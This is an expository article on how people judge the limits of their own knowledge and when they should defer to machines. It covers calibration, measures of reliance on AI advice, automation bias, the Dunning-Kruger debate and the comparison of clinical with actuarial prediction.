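# Knowing the limits of one's own knowledge and when to defer to machines

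## What does it mean to know one's limits and to defer to a machine?

Philosophers have long studied what it means to know the limits of one's own knowledge, and psychologists have run experiments on it for more than a century. To defer is to adopt another's judgement because of its source rather than because one has checked the reasons. Both matter when doctors, loan officers or chatbot users receive a recommendation from software and have to decide whether their own judgement or the software's is the better guide. They can err by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and a tumour missed through either error is equally serious.

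In German breast cancer screening, for example, two radiologists read each woman's X-ray images independently. If either finds something suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to call her back. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 12 screening sites where radiologists could use a program that rates the same images. If a radiologist marks the images as unsuspicious but the program has rated them highly suspicious, the program then shows an alert marking the suspicious region, which the radiologist accepts or rejects. Among the 260,739 women screened with the program's support, radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts. They accepted 1,077, and 204 of those women turned out to have breast cancer.

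When a program flags an image, a radiologist has to judge how likely it is that a human eye missed something in it and how likely the program is to be right. Track records help, but both judgements are about this particular image. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) mentions a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but errs on snowy landscapes. Experienced photographers override it there, meaning that they decide against the machine's recommendation, because they know that it fails in snow and that they can do better themselves. Someone who can vouch for neither themselves nor the machine can suspend judgement, which means declining to answer because they do not know enough.

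### Calibration and discrimination

Judging one's own reliability is part of metacognition, which means monitoring one's own knowledge and thinking and acting on the results. Psychologists study it largely by asking people how confident they are in each answer. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, give the example of a person who reports 75% confidence over many questions and gets 75% of them right. Discrimination, also called sensitivity or resolution (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025), is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

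A person can have the first ability without the second. Suppose two trainees, Ana and Ben, each sort ten practice scans into normal and suspicious and say how sure they are of each answer. Both get seven right.

| | Confidence on each of the 7 right answers | Confidence on each of the 3 wrong answers | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Ben | 95% | 60% | 84.5% | 70% |

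Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help find her mistakes. A supervisor with time to recheck three of her scans must pick them at random and will catch about one error on average. Ben is overconfident, but his three least confident answers are the three wrong ones, so the same supervisor would catch them all. Machines can show either pattern. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) describes a hypothetical language model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes the reverse, a respondent whose confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, even though every wrong answer gets 99%.

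The Brier score puts both properties into one number. It averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Ana scores 0.21 and Ben about 0.11. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, set out how the score splits into parts:

Brier score = variance of the results + calibration error − resolution

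The variance depends only on the share of right answers, so it is 0.21 for both trainees. Ana's calibration error and resolution are both zero. Ben's calibration error is 0.11, but his resolution of 0.21 more than offsets it. Ben's problem is also easier to fix. Rescaling his confidence scores against a record of past answers would greatly lower his 60%. Rescaling doesn't help Ana, because it would change all ten of her scores in the same way.

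The difference matters once Ana and Ben can use a program. Suppose it is right on eight of the ten scans. If Ana knows that and nothing more about where the program errs, her best choice at 70% is to follow it whenever they disagree, which makes her exactly as accurate as the program. Ben can keep the seven answers he is sure of and follow the program on the three he doubts. Even if the program gets only two of those three right, he and the program together get nine. This is called complementarity, which means that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone.

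Measuring how well people know their limits is difficult for two reasons. First, Fleming and Lau point out that a single overall self-rating ("how good is your memory, from 1 to 10?") cannot separate a reluctance to give low marks from an inability to tell good recall from bad. Either could lead someone with a poor memory to rate it at 8. Second, discrimination, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, depends on skill at the task. Someone guessing blindly between two options cannot do it, because their right answers are flukes. Researchers therefore often divide a person's discrimination by the best that anyone could achieve at that level of performance. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decision is lost when the person rates their confidence.

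### Taking advice, deferring and delegating

Much research on advice uses the "judge-advisor" set-up, in which a judge makes a first decision, hears from an adviser, and then makes the final one. In making the final decision, the judge may take advice in the ordinary sense or may defer. A radiologist who looks again at the region a program marked and now sees a faint mass is taking advice, and could defend the new reading without mentioning the program. Another radiologist looks again and still sees nothing, but defers by accepting the alert because the program has a good record on such images. Philosophers disagree over whether someone who defers should set their own reasons aside or weigh them together with the advice.

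Delegation is handing a whole decision to the machine before seeing its answer. The German program also tags examinations it rates as clearly normal, which made up well over half of the total. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read these. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group screened without the program, and 15.0% fewer women would have been called back. But radiologists found 20 cancers among the examinations tagged as normal in the group with AI support, and these would have gone undetected at that screening under delegation.

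Reliance is a broader term than any of these. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats reliance as behaviour, which an observer can record, and trust as an attitude. A client may distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice as the best option available. But the radiologist who now sees the mass and the one who defers press the same button, so a count of accepted alerts does not distinguish between them.

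### Four outcomes, and several ways to count them

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Right advice accepted | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Wrong advice rejected |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice from a machine, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice because one can tell them apart. Counting how often people make the correct choice can miss whether they could tell the difference. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI system was right in 75% of trials. Participants who saw only its overall advice followed right advice or rejected wrong advice in 61.8% of trials. The figure rose to 66.9% for participants who also saw explanations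 and a separate recommendation for each type of input, but they were no better at distinguishing right advice from wrong. Because the system was usually right, a person could raise this score by following its advice more often, and someone who always accepted it would have scored 75%.

Studies also define over-reliance differently, so the same behaviour can produce very different rates. Suppose a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from a machine that is wrong on 20 of them. On 12 of those 20, the person has already made the same mistake and sticks to it. On the other 8, the person starts with the right answer but twice switches to the wrong one. A researcher who counts every acceptance of wrong advice finds over-reliance in 14 of 20 cases, or 70%. A researcher who counts only switches from right to wrong finds it in 2 of 8, or 25%. If the person and the machine initially disagreed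 on 30 of the 100 decisions, a researcher who divides the two switches by those 30 gets about 7%.

All these methods are in current use. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten judged reliance by the final decision, ten counted switches, and two used a third scheme. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports an over-reliance rate of 1.7%, but this counts only cases in which the humans had the right answer and gave it up, so it cannot be compared with a rate that includes shared mistakes.

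Schemmer and colleagues argue for measuring reliance by counting how often people change their answers after seeing a machine's advice. When the person and the machine agree from the start, an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on the machine at all. There is also an ethical difference between advice that leads someone to abandon a right answer and advice that merely fails to correct a wrong one. The method requires people to answer before they see the advice, which many people outside a laboratory never do. It also misses people who would have had second thoughts if the machine had not agreed with them.

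Their own experiment shows why the two kinds of error need to be interpreted together. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and half of the advice they received was wrong. Without explanations, those who started with the right answer kept it against wrong advice 71.9% of the time, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But those who started with a wrong answer switched to right advice only 29.6% of the time. So participants switched about as often when the advice was wrong (28%) as when it was right (30%), and they seem mostly to have stuck with their first answer, whatever the machine recommended. A study that reported only over-reliance would have missed this, and such studies are common. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 used a measure named over-reliance and 8 used one named under-reliance.

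Researchers often measure how much advice changes a numerical estimate with the "weight of advice", which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the difference between the advice and their first estimate. Someone who first estimates 100, hears 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. The measure doesn't show whether they should have changed their estimate by that much.

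A deeper objection to scoring reliance by results is that it can count a sensible choice as an error. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in the one case in 100,000 where it errs, the table above records over-reliance, although following the AI was the sensible choice. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate when the person follows whichever source they can expect to do better. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) combine both ideas in one definition, under which people should rely on a system where it is accurate "or more precisely, where it is more accurate than humans". The results-based terms remain useful for counting errors, but a single case of over-reliance does not show that anyone judged badly.

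Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the expected result into the measure. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the machine's answer, given that it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(final choice = machine's answer | machine's answer ≠ person's answer)

They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and picks the better source each time. The person falls short of this ideal partly by following the machine too often or too rarely overall, and partly by following it in the wrong cases. This distinction is similar to the one between calibration and discrimination, because a person may follow the machine in the right share of disagreements and still choose the wrong ones.

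### Automation bias

Automation bias occurs when people rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information themselves, and make mistakes as a result. They may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an omission error) or act on the machine's wrong advice (a commission error).

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both omission and commission errors in one experiment. They asked 120 medical students to enter prescriptions for invented patients, each of whom had one drug on the list that was clearly dangerous for them. In some scenarios the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug but gave one for a safe drug. Prescribing the dangerous drug was an omission error, and dropping the safe one was a commission error. The students had been warned that alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could easily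 consult a standard drug reference. They missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios with no software checking and in 78% of those where the software checked but gave no alert, so only the difference can be attributed to the software.

Automation bias is one way people come to over-rely on a machine. A doctor can also over-rely by checking everything carefully and still being misled by a plausible wrong recommendation. The two cases are hard to tell apart in practice, because Lyell and colleagues cite studies in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a related problem, automation complacency, in which people tend to catch fewer of a machine's errors when it has generally been reliable and they are busy with other tasks. Students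 in the prescribing experiment also under-relied on the machine, overriding the warning and prescribing the dangerous drug in 8% of the scenarios with correct alerts.

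## How well do people know what they do not know?

Ana and Ben are invented, but psychologists have tested many real people in the same way. In *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1977) showed people 12 children's drawings and asked whether each came from Europe or Asia and how likely their answer was to be right. The participants got 53% right, hardly better than chance, but their average confidence was 68%. Others read market reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They got 47% right, with an average confidence of 65%.

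Overconfidence shrank as the questions became easier. Confidence and accuracy roughly matched when people got about 80% right, and on easier questions they tended to be underconfident. Part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact similar to one that affects the Dunning-Kruger effect, discussed below. But if the pattern holds even roughly, people overrate their answers most on hard questions, where good advice would help them most.

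People do worse still when they have to give a range instead of choosing between two answers. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa (1982), in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, asked business students to estimate quantities such as national egg production. The students were told to make each range wide enough that the true figure would fall outside it only 2% of the time, but it fell outside more than a third of the time. After they saw their results and tried again, it still fell outside about a fifth of the time. Psychologists call this overprecision, which means being too sure that one's estimate is close to the truth.

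People seem especially bad at judging how well they understand the way things work. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips, cylinder locks and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked, participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found much less of it for capital cities, film plots and procedures such as following a recipe. People notice at once when they can't name a capital, but they may mistake being able to picture a lock and its key for being able to explain how the lock works, and they are rarely asked to explain it in daily life.

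### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

The best-known claim about self-knowledge is that the least competent people are the least aware of their incompetence. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested Cornell University students on humour, logical reasoning and grammar. After each test the students estimated how they ranked among their peers and, in the logic and grammar studies, how many questions they had got right. When the students were divided into quarters by score, actual results rose steeply from the bottom quarter to the top, but estimates rose very little. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average and put themselves at the 62nd.

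In the first logic study, students in the bottom quarter thought they had answered 14.2 of 20 questions correctly, on average, but had answered 9.6. Students in the top quarter guessed almost the same number, 14.0, but had answered 16.9. Kruger and Dunning attributed the bottom quarter's error to a "dual burden". Judging whether a sentence is grammatical takes the same knowledge as writing a grammatical one, so people who lack that knowledge make mistakes and also fail to notice them.

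Two further experiments tested the explanation. In one, students from the top and bottom quarters of the grammar test came back to grade five of their classmates' papers. The weaker students graded less accurately (their grades had a correlation of 0.37 with the true scores, against 0.66 for the stronger students), and seeing better papers did not lower their opinion of their own. In the other, 140 students took a ten-problem logic test, and half then had about ten minutes of training in solving such problems. Students in the bottom quarter had solved 0.3 problems on average. Among them, the trained students lowered their estimate of their score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

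Critics soon pointed out that the chart could look the same even if poor performers had no special lack of insight. Suppose every student in a class would average 12 out of 20 over many tests. On any one test, luck spreads their scores from 6 to 18. They are all slightly optimistic and expect 14.

| Quarter of the class, by score | Score | Own estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 6 | 14 | +8 |
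| Second | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Third | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Top | 18 | 14 | −4 |

The bottom quarter looks deluded and the top quarter looks modest, though the students differ only in luck. This is regression to the mean. People selected for an extreme score were partly lucky or unlucky, so their other results, including their own estimates, tend to be less extreme. If the students took a second test, their luck would be different, and each of the four groups would average about 12, showing that all four had overestimated by about 2.

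The same table can arise without any luck. Suppose the scores reflect lasting differences in skill, but the students find it so hard to tell how they did that they all guess 14. A second test would then give the same result as the first. The bottom quarter still misjudges its scores by more than the top quarter does, because the shared guess is above the class average of 12. Kruger and Dunning had argued that regression could not explain why the error in their bottom quarter was nearly four times as large as in the top one, but general optimism combined with vague self-estimates can produce that kind of imbalance. Psychologists call this the "noise-plus-bias" account.

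### Separating insight from skill

Researchers cannot tell which of these accounts is right from a person's single guess about their total score, because an accurate guess may be luck. Confidence in each answer is more informative, provided that researchers adjust for skill. They do this with the ratio described earlier, called metacognitive efficiency.

They calculate it in three steps. First they measure skill. In a task with two possible answers, the evidence a person perceives varies from trial to trial and forms two overlapping bell curves, one for each correct answer. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and the further apart they are, the fewer mistakes the person makes. Next the researchers look only at the confidence ratings. They ask what d′ a perfectly self-aware person would need to produce ratings that separate right from wrong answers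 to the same extent. They call that value meta-d′. Finally they divide:

metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

A strong puzzle-solver with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.6 has the same efficiency, 0.8, as a weak one with a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.8. The weak solver's confidence is a poorer guide to which answers are right, but only because they have less evidence to go on.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, applied this method to the Dunning-Kruger effect in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal accepts before data collection. They gave 151 students and graduates puzzles that involved picking the missing piece of a pattern from two options. A first block of 48 puzzles measured skill. In a second block of 90, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, and at the end they estimated their overall result. Because the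 study measured skill and the error in self-estimates in separate blocks, luck in the first block could not create the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

The pattern still appeared, with less skilled people overestimating their rank more (a correlation of −0.57 between skill and error). Weaker solvers were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as the dual-burden account implies. But their metacognitive efficiency was no lower, and they were less confident than strong solvers. In a statistical model, differences in performance accounted for all of the overestimation, while differences in metacognition had a weak effect in the opposite direction. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the results refute the dual-burden account.

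The weakest solvers did little better than chance, so their average confidence of 2.3 out of 4 looks too high. McIntosh and colleagues reply that this may just be how people use the scale to say they are unsure, since the strongest solvers gave about the same rating when they were wrong.

Dunning had defended the effect earlier that year, after McIntosh and his colleague Sergio Della Sala criticised it in a magazine for psychologists. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) cited a study that grouped economics students by their grades in previous courses instead of their results on the exam they were predicting. The effect was smaller but still present. He also cited a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 of whom failed the assessment. Only three of the 36 realised they had failed before they saw a video of themselves. Dunning also argued that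 even if the causes were purely statistical, the misjudgements would be real and could do harm.

In *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) replied that they had never denied the pattern exists. They deny only that it shows a special lack of insight among poor performers. They argue that the pattern survives better controls because self-estimates are only loosely related to ability, and any loose relationship produces regression to the mean. The resuscitation class doesn't settle the matter either, because a class in which everyone expects to pass would produce the same figures.

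Dunning's strongest evidence came from Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*. They repeated the grammar and logic tests online with about 3,500 people each and compared two mathematical models. In both, people combine a prior belief about their ability with what they noticed while answering, so poor performers overestimate themselves even if they reason perfectly. In the first model, everyone misjudges whether an answer is right equally often (40% of the time in the best fit to the grammar data). In the second, the error rate falls as scores rise, from 45% for someone who gets nothing right to 35% for someone with full marks. The second model fitted the results of both tests better.

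The difference was too small to see on a chart that splits people into quarters, and McIntosh and Della Sala take this as support for their view. The two sets of results are compatible, since Jansen and colleagues and the registered report both found that weak performers are worse at judging individual answers. The registered report traced this weakness to having less evidence rather than to making poorer use of it.

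In the newest contribution, *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, Dawson and de Meza (2026) argue instead that overconfidence evolved as a signal of ability and should be greatest among the most capable. They reason that overconfidence does less harm to able people, since a near-expert driver who feels invincible is less likely to crash than a novice who does, and that able people gain more from being thought able. Their article for general readers, *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (2026), explains how they tested this on data from a large replication of the 1999 experiments. They built on the idea of grouping people by the score they expected rather than the score they got, and used a method that allows for chance in both numbers. People with high expectations did better on the test and also overestimated themselves more.

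Grouping people by expectation creates its own bias, because those who happened to guess too high end up in the confident group. The result therefore depends on how well the statistical method removes chance from the guesses. It is also hard to reconcile with evidence from chess, where ratings are based on many games and luck matters less. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) found that low-rated tournament players overestimated their strength the most and that top-rated players were calibrated.

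### What survives

Nobody in the dispute denies that people are poor at rating themselves overall. In the registered report, self-estimates correlated with actual performance at only 0.43 for rank and 0.47 for score. People also tend to rate themselves above average, though not on everything. Kruger and Dunning note that few people overrate their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs, because people who have no idea how to begin know that they can't do it. APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes research by Carmen Sanchez and Dunning on a "beginner's bubble", suggesting that complete novices are not overconfident but become so after a little experience.

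Both camps also accept that people can be confidently wrong when they apply a mistaken rule. In Dunning's example, £100 invested for 20 years at 5% compound interest grows to £265. People who think it grows by £5 every year answer £200 and are quite sure of it, while people without a theory are more aware that they are guessing. The questions on the cognitive reflection test invite such errors. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Dunning–Kruger effects in reasoning* reports that people who made the most errors on this test overestimated their score more than threefold.

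The 1999 training experiment may also involve a misconception. Students who solve an average of 0.3 problems out of ten are probably applying a wrong rule consistently, and the training taught them the right one, which let them see their errors. If so, the experiment shows how to correct a misconception but provides less evidence about weak performers in general.

It is still unclear how common such cases are. Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, found that students who did badly on an English test were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. But a study described by Dolan (2025), in *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*, found that people who know little about politics generally admit it. The difference affects decisions about when to defer, because a person who feels unsure has a reason to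 look for help, while a person with a wrong rule sees no need for it and may reject good advice.

### Experts outside their field

Experts can know what they don't know within their own subject and still misjudge where that subject ends. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) discusses the chemist Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested the claim and found no such effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. In Ballantyne's terms, an expert has enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser has both in one field but passes judgement in another where they lack at least one.

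Most trespassing is harder to spot than Pauling's, because many questions belong to several fields at once. Explaining the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, and few people are expert in all four. Ballantyne concludes that researchers should be far less confident about many important questions. He thinks they may still investigate such questions, or learn the other field first, as the philosopher Al Mele did with the neuroscience of free will, but that they are wrong to hold a confident opinion without learning it.

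Some philosophers think this overstates the importance of the borders between fields. Suppose a cancer specialist recommends a bone marrow transplant, but the blood specialist in charge of the patient rejects the advice because the patient cannot absorb enough food to survive one. The blood specialist has overruled an expert in that expert's own field, but for a good reason, and has taken more of the patient's condition into account. On this view, judging a question in a neighbouring field is often not trespassing, because neighbouring fields share much of their evidence and many of their methods.

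In *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, DiPaolo (2021) argues that experts who make claims outside their field abuse their authority as experts. Laypeople who rightly trust a chemist about chemistry may be unable to tell that the trust no longer applies when the chemist talks about cancer. For DiPaolo, an account of what is wrong with trespassing should cover even trespassers who never admit that they have left their field, and it should explain why it matters that they are experts.

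Having the right evidence and skills may still not be enough. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley accept that outsiders have both more often than most philosophers suppose, but argue that outsiders also need a sense of how and to whom to defer. By deferring, they mean taking others' opinions very seriously and dissenting with caution, which demands less than adopting those opinions. People learn how and to whom to defer mostly through long experience in a field. An outsider can read the published studies without learning which disputes are settled or whose objections carry weight, and so may not notice when an argument has gone wrong.

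Laypeople face a similar difficulty when they choose between experts who disagree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes someone who trusts one expert over another because the second has compromising financial interests. But the layperson lacks the expertise to judge how far such interests distort each expert's views. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that judges and jurors can often use credentials and track record to recognise a witness who is testifying outside their field. Checking whether someone is an expert in the right field takes less knowledge than deciding which of two real experts is right.

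### What improves self-knowledge

Weather forecasters are the standard example of people who know how much they know. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time. Forecasters state a probability, learn within a day or so whether it rained, and do this hundreds of times a year. Doctors often don't find out whether they were right, because patients recover on their own, go elsewhere or never have the test that would settle the diagnosis. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981), Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead found that doctors seeing patients with coughs greatly overestimated the probability of pneumonia.

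Kruger and Dunning list several reasons why everyday experience does so little to correct people's views of their own ability. Others rarely tell them that they did badly, and some tasks never reveal what a better decision would have achieved. Even when people clearly fail, the cause may be bad luck or lack of effort rather than lack of skill. Among the 36 medical students who failed the resuscitation assessment, the number who knew they had failed rose from three to 17 after they watched the video of their performance, and the other 19 still didn't know.

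Chess players should find it easy to judge their own skill, because they win or lose and a public rating sums up their results. But the 3,388 players whom Heck and colleagues surveyed, who had 18.8 years of tournament experience on average, put their true strength 89 points above their rating. A player that much stronger than an opponent would outscore them by nearly two to one. The players may have believed they were improving faster than their ratings showed, but a year later only 11.3% of the overconfident ones had reached the level they claimed.

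Store managers who compete in repeated tournaments at work also show persistent overconfidence. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman and colleagues (2022) compared the managers' predictions of their next result with what their past results implied, and found 48% overconfident and 21% underconfident. Experienced managers were also prone to overconfidence. Memory is part of the explanation, since managers tended to remember poor results as better than they had been.

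Fast and clear feedback is therefore not enough. One likely reason forecasters and chess players differ is that their feedback measures different things. When a forecaster gives events a 70% chance, the record shows whether about 70% of them happened. A chess player's rating measures the player's results but doesn't test the player's opinion of them. Forecasters also have little to gain from believing they are better than they are.

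Experiments in which people receive feedback on their confidence support this reading. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for Calibration*, asked people 200 questions per session, had them give a probability for each answer, and then showed them how their probabilities compared with their results. Most of the improvement came after the first session. The gains carried over only partly to other kinds of question, so a person who has learned how far to trust their judgement on one subject may have to learn it again on another. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Welton Chang and colleagues, 2016) reports on a four-year tournament in forecasting political events, where volunteers given less than an hour of training in reasoning with probabilities had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers.

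## In which decisions do machines judge better than experts?

People who know how often they are right still need to know whether a machine would be right more often. A formula worked out on paper can serve as the machine, so researchers began making this comparison long before computers. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men released on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offence and whether he had held a job, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists also assessed the men, and *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives the results for two of the psychiatrists. Both the psychiatrists' and the count's predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 80% to 86% of the time. Predictions that he would break it were right 51% of the time for the count and one psychiatrist,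 and 30% for the other. The count also produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left many undecided.

### Meehl's comparison

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* gathered about 20 studies comparing clinical with mechanical prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert combines the facts of a case in their head, while in mechanical prediction a fixed rule combines them, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the rule did at least as well as the experts in every study.

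The comparison is fair only if the expert sees everything that goes into the formula. If a formula used a blood test that the doctor never saw, its success might show only that the blood test was useful. It is still fair for experts to have extra information, since that can only help them, and in most studies they had it. In 1943, for example, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from school grades and an aptitude test. The counsellors had both, plus other test scores, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

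A formula's inputs can be expert judgements. A 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia used a scale of 30 items, many of them psychiatrists' impressions of the patient. Among patients who recovered fully, the scale had predicted the result correctly for 90%, and the psychiatric staff for 52%. The studies therefore show that experts are worse than a fixed rule at combining their observations, not that they are poor observers.

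*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were on average about 10% more accurate than experts' predictions. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The mechanical advantage held whatever the experts' profession or experience, and it was larger when the information included an interview.

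Grove and Meehl counted 64 of the 136 studies as favouring the formula, 64 as roughly ties and 8 as favouring the experts. Getting 60% of cases right against 50%, for example, was enough to count as a win. They looked for a field in which experts reliably did better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. They also argue that ties should count in the formula's favour because it is cheaper, which is a good reason to use it but doesn't make it more accurate. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula.

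*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) also found this gap in hiring and university admissions. It analysed 25 samples from 17 studies, matching the information available to experts and formulas as closely as possible. For job performance, the correlation between predictions and later results was more than 50% higher for formulas than for experts, even though some of the experts knew the jobs and organisations well. Because this figure compares correlations, it isn't comparable with the 10% above.

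### Why formulas do better

One reason machines can judge better than experts is that they are more consistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that imitated their ratings by applying the average weight they gave each test score. Every formula predicted the patients' diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated, because the clinicians had varied their weights from case to case, which made their judgments less accurate overall. The improvement was small, but 15 studies have repeated the result.

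People also give facts the wrong weights. Formulas with weights fitted to past cases did best in the 136 studies, but Grove and Meehl cite research in which equal weights did remarkably well. Choosing relevant facts and using them the same way every time may matter more than precise weights. Practice doesn't seem to make people as accurate as formulas. In another of Goldberg's experiments, judges learned immediately after each of 861 trials whether they were right, but still did much worse than a formula that gave equal weight to four variables. Feedback can teach people how confident to be, as it does with weather forecasters, without teaching them to combine evidence as well as a formula does.

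Recht adds a mathematical reason, which depends on how researchers score predictions. Suppose 100 men with identical records apply for parole, and 30 of them would reoffend if released. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the best forecast from the records alone is a 30% risk for every man, which scores 0.21. A psychiatrist who follows hunches might give half the men a 10% risk and the other half 50%. If the hunches are worthless, so that 30% of each half would reoffend, the score worsens to 0.25.

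The same holds for any scoring rule that averages over cases. If *x* stands for a particular record, then:

average score = Σ (nₓ / N) × [qₓ S(pₓ, 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(pₓ, 0)]

Here N is the total number of people, nₓ is the number with record *x*, and qₓ is the share of those people who reoffend. S is the score for forecasting pₓ when the person does (1) or doesn't (0) reoffend. The only fact about people in the square brackets is the group's share, qₓ, so the best forecast for each record depends only on that share and the scoring rule. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of score determines in advance which method is best.

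He concludes that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition". This is true only when the expert has no information beyond the record. If the psychiatrist's hunches were right, and 10% of one half and 50% of the other would reoffend, the score would improve to 0.17. Experts in most of the 136 studies had extra information and could have gained from it in the same way. They rarely did, which is an empirical finding about experts and does not follow from a definition.

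The formula also needs good estimates of those shares, which come from past cases. Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay unchanged for decades, although they no longer work well after a few years. Grove and Meehl point out that an expert's experience goes out of date too, and that a clerk can recheck a formula by counting its hits and misses.

### Where the evidence applies

Recht takes from Meehl three conditions for trusting the formula. The question must have only a few possible answers, the data must be machine-readable, and success must mean doing well on average over many cases. "Will this prisoner reoffend?" has only two possible answers. "What is troubling this patient, and what might help?" is open-ended, and Meehl thought that experts were indispensable for such questions.

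Machines now handle far more kinds of data and questions than they did in Meehl's time. In 1986 he noted that computers could barely recognise printed characters. Language models can now process a patient's whole electronic record and answer open-ended questions about it, but a century of studies of parole and college grades does not show that these answers are good. The condition about averages still applies, and it matters most to the person whose case is being decided. Recht notes that a doctor or judge may consider benefits to an individual that the score leaves out.

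Some critics doubt that the studies resemble real expert work. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) describes a typical design in which experts name the features they look at and a statistician builds a rule from them. Experts may not know which features they respond to. Other research finds that people judge well with simple rules of thumb in familiar settings. The objection is weaker for the studies of counsellors and hospital staff, who were judging real students and patients as part of their work.

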